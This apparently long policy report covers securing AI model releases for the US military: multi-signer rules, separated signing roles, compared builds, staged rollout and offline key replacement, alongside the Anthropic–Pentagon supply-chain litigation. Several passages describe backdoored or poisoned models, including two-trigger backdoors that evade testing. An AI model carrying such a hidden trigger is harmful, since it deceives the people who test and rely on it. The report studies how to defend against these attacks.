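Section 1512 does not mention signatures, so the Pentagon can decide whether to require them. The section requires the policy to adopt security frameworks that industry recognises, which could help introduce a common format for signing models.

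Section 1513 deals with contractors. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the Pentagon must write a security framework for the AI it acquires and add it to its contracting rules. The framework explicitly covers model weights, along with the source code, data and software used to develop the model, and must address data poisoning and tampering. It would apply to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon, including the developers, contractors and cloud providers in the first table. The military staff who move and install a model would need separate rules.

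Congress asked for a plan with milestones and a status update by 16 June 2026, but set no deadline for the framework itself. An earlier security scheme for defence contractors, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, began with the 2020 defence act and was not final until autumn 2025. The new framework has to build on existing schemes like that one, which may save time. But the Pentagon must also weigh the benefits of each new contracting requirement against how much it would slow AI development and deployment.

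### Could Anthropic change a model already in use?

The lawsuit grew out of a disagreement over how the Pentagon could use Claude. Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused on 26 February 2026. The next day, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk.

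The terms were only contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on Claude Gov and could not directly see how the Pentagon was using the model.

The Pentagon's case at first rested partly on the possibility of interference. In a memo of 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. He also described Claude as a black box that could contain "hidden biases or backdoors". On 17 March he told the court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

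Michael also pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use. Judge Lin found no sign that Anthropic had acted to stop it.

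The government's argument changed after Anthropic explained that it could not access a deployed model. In his next declaration, a week later, Michael discussed only the risk of model updates. The government later told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern" and argued instead that Anthropic might supply a new version it had deliberately poisoned.

This narrowed the dispute considerably. Anthropic may have no way to change a deployed model, as it says, and still decide how to train the next one, as the Pentagon says.

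### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law behind this designation concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no basis for expecting Anthropic to do so. She wrote that many suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box AI model. She also noted that Michael told Anthropic the day after the formal designation that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. She concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public statements.

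Judge Lin also pointed out that the Pentagon had not explained why its own tests would miss hidden biases. Lamerton and Roger's auditors mostly missed a planted loyalty, which is one reason to doubt tests that rely on prompts. That doubt applies just as much to models from a developer that accepts all the Pentagon's terms.

In a separate case on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached a different result and upheld another designation of Anthropic by two votes to one. That designation was made under a broader 2018 law on supply chain security. The majority held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product under this law without a bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic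 a supply chain risk*).

Anthropic told the appeals court, too, that it had no back door or "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, argued similarly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier's power to withhold or alter important technology can endanger operations even if the supplier intends no sabotage.

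Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" to mean subversive and deceptive acts, which would not include a contractor openly enforcing its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and being labelled a security threat.

The majority's point about new versions fairly describes the Pentagon's dependence on its suppliers. If the Pentagon keeps an old model, it gives up later improvements. But this risk is slower and easier to manage than a remote shutdown, because the Pentagon can test a new version, reject it and keep using the old one while it looks for another supplier. How well this protects the Pentagon depends on how well its tests work. A signature would not have helped settle the dispute, because the Pentagon was worried about updates that really did come from Anthropic.

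The two rulings concern different designations, so both can stand. Judge Lin set aside one designation. The D.C. Circuit upheld the other, which lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 20 November Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

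### Testing one model before the next arrives

The Pentagon has strong reasons to adopt new models quickly. An old model may be worse at a task than its successor, or have a weakness that the successor fixes. Removing a supplier also creates a deadline. In March the Pentagon gave its offices at most 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, so any office that relied on Claude had to find and check a replacement in that time.

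Suppose a developer releases a new model every 90 days and the testing office takes 60 days to check each one. Each model enters service 60 days after its release and stays until its successor is ready 90 days later, so the armed forces are always using a model between 60 and 150 days old. If each check took 120 days and the office could test only one model at a time, it would fall another 30 days behind with every release. It would have to skip some models, hire more testers or test less thoroughly.

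Checking signatures adds almost nothing to this delay. A computer that hashes one gigabyte per second can process a terabyte of weights in about 17 minutes, so urgency doesn't justify skipping the check. Armed forces in a hurry will be tempted to shorten the behaviour tests, which take much longer but are the main chance to notice a backdoor that was already in the model when the developer signed it.

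It is also hard to know when those tests have gone on long enough. Help Net Security contrasts this with inspections under a Cold War treaty that banned one Soviet missile but allowed another with an identical first stage. Inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring neutrons, but a model's weights give no such outward sign of what the model will do.

Running the same tests for longer may add little. Suppose a backdoor's trigger has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in any given test prompt. Then 10,000 prompts have only about a 1% chance of including it, and doubling the number raises that to about 2%. The office would probably do better to spend the extra weeks on a different kind of test, such as comparing the weights with those of a trusted earlier version. Meanwhile, it could let the new model do low-risk work, such as summarising routine documents, and keep the old one for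 anything that affects targeting.

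## What would stop one stolen key or one altered build from reaching fielded systems?

Whoever took Realtek's key needed nothing else to sign a driver in the company's name, and the SolarWinds attackers had to alter the code on only one build server. Publishers and customers can set up their systems so that an attacker has to succeed in several places and a successful attack does less harm. No single control works against both a stolen key and an altered build. Each control uses up money, time or flexibility, which can be hard for armed forces to spare.

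### Several signers

Under a "k of n" rule, a computer accepts a release only if at least k of n named signers have signed it. If the rule is two of three, a thief who copies one key cannot sign an acceptable release with it alone. The publisher can still issue releases when one signer is ill or has lost a key, which it could not do if all three had to sign.

In *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) built this rule into The Update Framework (TUF), an open-source design for secure updates that grew out of the updater for the Tor anonymity network. The rule needs no new cryptography, because the publisher attaches a list of ordinary signatures and the computer counts the valid ones.

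The main drawback is having more keys to look after. A small organisation may end up storing several of them together, and Samuel and colleagues warn that they are no safer than a single key if it does. Uptane, a standard for updating the computers in vehicles, uses many of the same ideas and recommends requiring more signers for keys that could do more harm, for example five of eight administrators for the most powerful keys and three of four for the list of approved files.

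Extra signers do not help if an attacker can get enough of them to sign a malicious file. In August 2008 an intruder in Red Hat's signing system got the company's signature on malicious versions of OpenSSH, a remote-login program, although Red Hat believed that special hardware had kept the key itself safe. Samuel and colleagues therefore treat an attacker who can get any file signed as if they had the key.

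### Separate keys for separate jobs

TUF also divides the work among four roles, each with its own keys:

- The targets role signs the list of approved files and their hashes.
- The release role signs a record of which lists are current, so that nobody can combine files from different releases.
- The timestamp role frequently signs a short-lived note about the latest release, so that a computer can tell when someone is withholding updates.
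- The root role states which keys belong to each role and can replace them.

The table shows what an attacker could do with different keys, assuming the attacker can also answer a computer's requests for updates, for example by taking over a download server.

| Keys the attacker has | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | Withhold updates until another signed list expires |
| Timestamp and release | Also combine files from different releases |
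| Targets | Nothing yet |
| Timestamp, release and targets | Install malicious software |
| Root | Name new keys for every role, then install malicious software |

In practice the separation is weaker, because a server often uses both the timestamp and release keys automatically. An intruder on that server may get both, and then needs only the targets keys. Samuel and colleagues therefore recommend several signers for the targets and root roles, and consider keys much safer on offline machines.

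Uptane divides the work further, between two stores of signed information. The Image repository holds the approved files, and the publishers keep its most important keys offline. The Director repository lists the files each vehicle should install, so some of its keys must be online. The vehicle's main computer installs a file only if both repositories have approved it. An intruder who takes over the Director can therefore choose only among genuine files, although a bad combination could still do harm. Some of a vehicle's smaller computers lack this protection because they can check only the Director's signature.

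Uptane mentions the military as a customer that might want to run its own Director, which would decide which files its vehicles install. The vehicle maker would still sign those files. In a stricter version, the maker's Director must also agree. This protects the vehicles if attackers take over either Director, but it also lets either side block an update.

Armed forces could treat AI models the same way. The developer would sign the weights, and the military testing office would sign a list of the releases approved for each kind of system. After its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon is unlikely to want a version that gives a supplier a veto.

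### Building twice and comparing the results

Requiring several signers and separate roles would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack, because every signer would have signed the same altered build. SolarWinds has since redesigned its build system around comparing builds.

SolarWinds made a first change within about six weeks of learning of the attack. According to its paper *Setting the New Standard in Secure Software Development* (2022), from January 2021 the company traced Orion's finished files back to the source files used to build them and compared the hashes of those source files with the ones in its repository. The attackers had swapped a source file during the build, so this check should have exposed them, unless they could tamper with the check too.

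SolarWinds' new system builds each product in two environments. Developers use the standard one. The validation environment repeats the build without an internet connection, and almost nobody has access to it. Each environment signs a record of its steps, and SolarWinds checks that the files from both match. Each build machine exists for only one task, so malware could not wait there for the next build the way SUNSPOT did. SolarWinds' *Secure by Design*, published in June 2023, adds that a third environment runs security scans and that no one person has access to all three.

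Developers control what they build but not how the system checks it. SolarWinds rejected two popular build services because they let developers define every step in a file in their own repository. The company had more than 500 engineers and did not want its security to depend on every one of them following the checks.

The comparison takes work to set up because even unaltered builds differ in details such as timestamps. SolarWinds had to remove these details, but could not do so for the Windows installers it sends to customers. It instead compares the components inside the installers, and argues that these contain all the code that runs. But installers can generally run commands of their own, so an attacker who altered only the installer might escape this comparison. SolarWinds released the first products from the new system in July 2021 and planned to move others to it throughout 2022.

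Most software is much further from being exactly reproducible. *The Artifact Promotion Control Model* (Gavrilov and Ylli, 2026) cites a study that rebuilt 1,096 container images, which package a program with the libraries it needs. Only 70 had the same library versions as the originals, and only four were identical byte for byte.

A KPMG security consultant said at a SolarWinds webcast that an attacker would need "double the effort" to alter two builds, Cybersecurity Dive reported. That is true only if the two build environments have little in common. SolarWinds runs the same build process on the same source in both, and both take libraries from one internal store. A malicious library in that store would enter both builds, and the results would still match. SolarWinds therefore relies on scanning libraries before it uses them to catch the problem.

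SolarWinds first considered running up to three parallel builds. An attacker would have had to succeed three times in exactly the same way, according to Dark Reading's *SolarWinds Experimenting With New Software Build System*. The system SolarWinds later described runs two parallel builds and uses the third environment for scans.

Having outsiders repeat the build can provide more independence. SLSA describes "rebuilders", separate organisations that build a project's source on their own machines and publish the results. A defence ministry could do the same for the software around a model if the supplier gave it the source code.

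### What two signers and two builds achieve

Suppose that a publisher has three signers, that an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each one's key, and that two must sign. The attacker gets at least two keys with probability

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

or 0.725%, compared with 5% if there were only one signer. The computers receiving the release must enforce the rule. If they accept any one of the three signatures, the risk is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14.3%, which is worse than having a single signer.

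Now suppose that all three signers sign the output of one build, and that the attacker has a 2% chance of altering it. The chance that at least one of the two defences fails is

1 − (1 − 0.00725) × (1 − 0.02) ≈ 0.027

or about 2.7%. Most of the remaining risk comes from the build, so adding signers achieves little. Requiring three of five would reduce the total only to about 2.1%.

A second build helps far more. If the two builds must match and the attacker has to alter both, that happens with probability 0.02², or 0.04%. The total becomes

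1 − (1 − 0.00725) × (1 − 0.0004) ≈ 0.0076

or about 0.76%.

These figures assume that the three keys and two builds are all independent of one another, so compromising one brings an attacker no closer to compromising another. In practice, one compromise often makes the next easier. At 3CX, the attackers moved through one network until they reached both the Windows and Mac build servers.

If the signers all use the same signing software, and there is a further 1% chance that a flaw in it exposes every key, the risk from the keys rises from 0.725% to about 1.7%. If the three keys are on one machine, where an intruder would get all of them, the risk returns to 5%.

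Builds can also share a weakness. If both fetch a library from the same store, and there is a 1% chance that an attacker has altered it there, comparing the builds won't detect the alteration. The total risk rises from 0.76% to about 1.8%.

Nobody knows the real probabilities, and Samuel and colleagues wrote that this kind of risk "cannot be clearly quantified". The example is still useful for deciding what to improve next. It leaves out malicious source code, which two uncompromised build systems would both compile, and backdoors that a model learns in training.

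### Why weights are harder to compare

The publisher can compare two builds of the software around a model, including the program that loads the weights and any filters on the model's output. Comparing the weights themselves this way rarely works, because two untampered training runs usually produce different weights.

In the earlier toy release, the weights were 12, 20 and 6, and their hash was 5. A second honest run might give 12, 21 and 6, with a hash of 6. A poisoned run would also give a different hash, so nobody could tell from the mismatch whether something was wrong. The second run would also cost about as much as the first.

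The developer can record the weights' hash when training ends and check it at every later stage. Gavrilov and Ylli recommend the equivalent for ordinary software, which they call promotion: build the program once, then move the same file through testing and into use without rebuilding it. A matching hash shows that nobody has replaced the weights since the developer recorded it, but not that nobody tampered with the training.

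### Signing what the tests showed

A testing office can sign a statement that a given release passed certain tests, much as CoSAI wants publishers to do. For a military release, the statement could list the hashes of the weights, tokenizer, configuration and software, along with the tests, their results and the hardware used. A fielded computer would install a release only if the release's hashes matched those in a valid statement.

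The toy release had a manifest of 5, 24 and 8, and the manifest's hash was 4. The office signs a statement that the release with hash 4 passed. If someone then changes the configuration so that its hash is 9 instead of 8, the manifest's hash becomes 5 and the statement no longer applies. The office then has to test the release again or explain why the change does not matter.

Requiring each system to match the tested version exactly could cause a lot of unnecessary testing, because some settings have to differ between vehicles. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) proposes deciding in advance which parts must match. The model version, its instructions and its safety settings would have to be the same as in the tests, but a setting that only identifies where the system runs could differ.

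Azarang examined a real release process that lacked this link. An automated system had approved a release even though the field identifying what had been tested was empty in all 14 of the release's test records. The only remaining identifier was the same for two different releases, so nobody could tell from the records which one had passed. A simple error caused the problem, and the people running the system fixed it within a week.

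Azarang also surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms for building software or running AI models. By default, none recorded a hash-based identifier covering the model version, instructions, tools and other settings that affect behaviour. Of the 27 platforms for running models and agents, 16 recorded version numbers, which are weaker than hashes because someone can change what a version number refers to. The survey covered only default settings described in public documents, so a customer might be able to add the missing record, but an armed force using one of these platforms should not assume that the record exists.

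A signed statement that a model passed its tests can be accurate even if the model has a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that requires two triggers at once, such as signs that the model is working on American software and the name of a particular organisation. If the tests never include that name, the backdoor stays inactive. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest that someone could train an autonomous weapon not to attack targets with a certain visual marking. Testers who never showed it that marking would see normal behaviour and could honestly sign that it had passed.

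The signed statement would become useful again once someone discovered the backdoor. The hash would identify every system running those weights, and the list of tests would show what the testers had not tried.

### Releasing in stages and going back

Publishers can also limit how many systems receive a bad release before anyone notices. Uptane recommends testing an update on reserved vehicles before sending it to the rest. Suppose an army has 1,000 vehicles, updates ten of them, and waits two weeks. If a problem appears in that time, the army can withhold the update from the other 990. But the wait also delays genuine repairs to those vehicles by two weeks.

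Staging works best against faults that appear quickly on any machine, which the backdoors at ASUS and SolarWinds did not.

When a release goes wrong, the quickest fix is usually to reinstall the previous one. Gavrilov and Ylli recommend keeping the old, approved file for this purpose. Rebuilding it from the old source could produce a different file.

Going back to an earlier release conflicts with the rule that a computer should reject versions older than the installed one. Uptane enforces that rule by putting a release counter on each file, and the vehicle rejects any file whose counter is lower than the installed one's. To reinstall an old file, the publisher must use offline keys to sign it again with a higher counter. If release 7 turns out to be faulty, for example, the publisher can sign the files from release 6 again as release 8.

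A unit with no connection might wait a long time for that signature. An armed force could instead sign permission in advance to return from release 7 to release 6 for a limited period, and store both releases on the vehicle. An intruder could use the same permission, so it should not allow a return to a release with a serious known weakness.

Toradex's *First Steps with Secure Offline Updates* describes computers that automatically return to the last working version if an update fails. This helps when a new model will not start, but a model with a backdoor would normally start without any problem, so it would not trigger the rollback.

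### Replacing a key without a network

After a signing key is stolen, the publisher has to get every computer to trust a new one. The Linux distribution Fedora faced this problem in August 2008, when an intruder got into its signing server. Fedora distributed its new key in a package signed with the old one. If the intruder was able to use the old key, they could have distributed a false replacement the same way.

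TUF avoids this by giving the job to the root role, whose signers sign a new list of keys. A computer accepts the list if enough of the root signers it already trusts have signed it. Someone can bring the list to a disconnected machine on a USB stick. The courier cannot forge it, so the machine does not have to trust the courier or the stick. *Offline Updates*, from the software company Foundries.io, describes devices that check for the required number of signatures before starting an update from a USB drive.

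The root keys have no such backup. If an attacker has enough of them to satisfy the rule, the publisher must deliver new ones by another trusted route, such as a visit from a known technician.

TUF's signed lists expire because a courier who cannot forge the new list might still fail to deliver it. Once a list has expired, the computer stops accepting updates based on it, even if nobody has told the computer about the theft. Uptane suggests about a year for the root list and perhaps a day for the Director's other lists. A day is too short for a unit that may be disconnected for months, but a longer period gives a thief more time to use a stolen key.

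Expiry also depends on the computer's clock. If an attacker sets the clock back, an expired list looks current, and if the attacker sets it forward, the computer rejects genuine updates. Computers that use Uptane refuse any time earlier than one they have already accepted, which limits how far back an attacker can set the clock. Uptane also advises against using civilian GPS for the time, because false GPS signals are common.

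The full Uptane system is awkward to use offline because its Director normally prepares instructions for a particular vehicle after receiving a list of what that vehicle has installed. A publisher could prepare instructions for every vehicle in advance, but Uptane calls this "quite difficult in practical application".

After a serious key compromise, Uptane recommends updating the affected vehicles by hand. Owners would take their cars to a dealer, who would inspect them and replace the software, because the maker may not be able to update a compromised computer safely remotely. An army would have to bring its vehicles to a depot or send technicians to them, which could take months and might be impossible during a war.

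### How the controls would have worked against five attacks

Nobody has repeated these attacks with the controls in place, so the entries are judgements based on the published accounts. "Stops" assumes the publisher set up the control properly and customers' computers enforced it.

| Attack | Several signers | Separate roles | Compared builds | Stages and rollback | Offline key replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
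| Stuxnet | Stops the valid signature, not the worm | Misses | Misses | Misses | Limits |
| ASUS | Stops | Stops | Misses | Misses | Limits |
| SolarWinds | Misses | Misses | Stops | Misses | Misses |
| 3CX | Misses | Misses | Stops | Limits | Misses |
| TanStack | Stops | Stops | Stops | Limits | Misses |

Stuxnet spread by itself, so controls on a publisher's update system would not have affected it. Requiring two signers could have kept its drivers from getting a valid signature, but the unsigned 2009 version also infected computers. Disconnected machines could have rejected the drivers if someone had brought them a notice about the stolen key, though too late for the first victims.

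The attackers at ASUS could sign files and put them on the update servers. If ASUS had also required a second person's signature, or a list of approved files signed with an offline key, the attackers would have needed another key. Comparing builds during ASUS's normal release process would have missed the attack, because the attackers altered a finished program and never sent it through a build. A signer who required two matching builds before signing would have refused the file.

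Whether comparing two builds would have exposed the SolarWinds and 3CX attacks depends on how separate the second build was. The 3CX attackers controlled the build servers and may have replaced libraries at the source from which the build fetched them. A second build that used those libraries would have matched the first. Releasing in stages could have limited the harm at 3CX, but only if the company had taken seriously the alarms that customers' security software was already raising. It would have done little against the SolarWinds backdoor, which nobody found for months.

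At TanStack, requiring a second signature from outside the hijacked release job would have stopped the upload, and the signer would have had good reason to refuse because the tests had failed. Independent rebuilds would have exposed the malicious packages, and waiting a day before installing would have protected most customers.

None of the five attacks began with malicious source code, unlike the AsyncAPI attack, so the table somewhat overstates how well comparing builds works.

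### Objections from the field

Military users may object that extra signers will delay urgent fixes. Requiring signatures from any two of three signers, rather than all three, should keep the delay small. If each signer is unreachable 10% of the time, all three are available 72.9% of the time, while at least two are available 97.2% of the time. These figures again assume independence. An attack on one headquarters could make all three signers unreachable, so they should work in different places.

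Letting someone approve a release with a single emergency key would be faster than requiring two signatures, but a thief would then need to steal only that key. Collecting two signatures should take minutes or hours, so most of the delay will come from testing. When signers are unavailable, a unit can often turn off the affected function or return to an earlier release it already has permission to use.

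A more serious objection is that signers may approve files without checking them. Careless signers still offer some protection against key theft, because a thief with one key needs another, but they offer none against an altered build or an attacker who can put a file in the signing queue.

Azarang would require each approval to cover the release that was tested and to come after the test evidence, but acknowledges that this check cannot distinguish a considered approval from a routine one. Giving each signer a specific condition to confirm would help. One signer's device could sign only if two builds of the software match, and another's only if the testing office's statement lists the same hashes as the release. The organisation could also occasionally circulate a deliberately mismatched release to see who signs it.

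Units in combat cannot wait for a notice about a stolen key, and such a notice must not disable a system they are using. Armed forces can address much of this problem by setting separate rules for installing a release and for using one. An expired list or withdrawn key would stop a computer from installing anything new, but the release already on it would keep working until someone with authority decided to stop using it. Toradex's devices already let a critical application block an update that would interrupt it.

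A unit may therefore go on using a model with a known backdoor. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the model does. A commander might reasonably keep a compromised model that schedules maintenance but stop using one that selects targets. Commanders can make that choice only if the unit has an earlier approved release on board or has practised working without the model.

An order that disables a model everywhere would also be useful to an enemy who could forge it, so such an order should need at least as many signatures as a new release.
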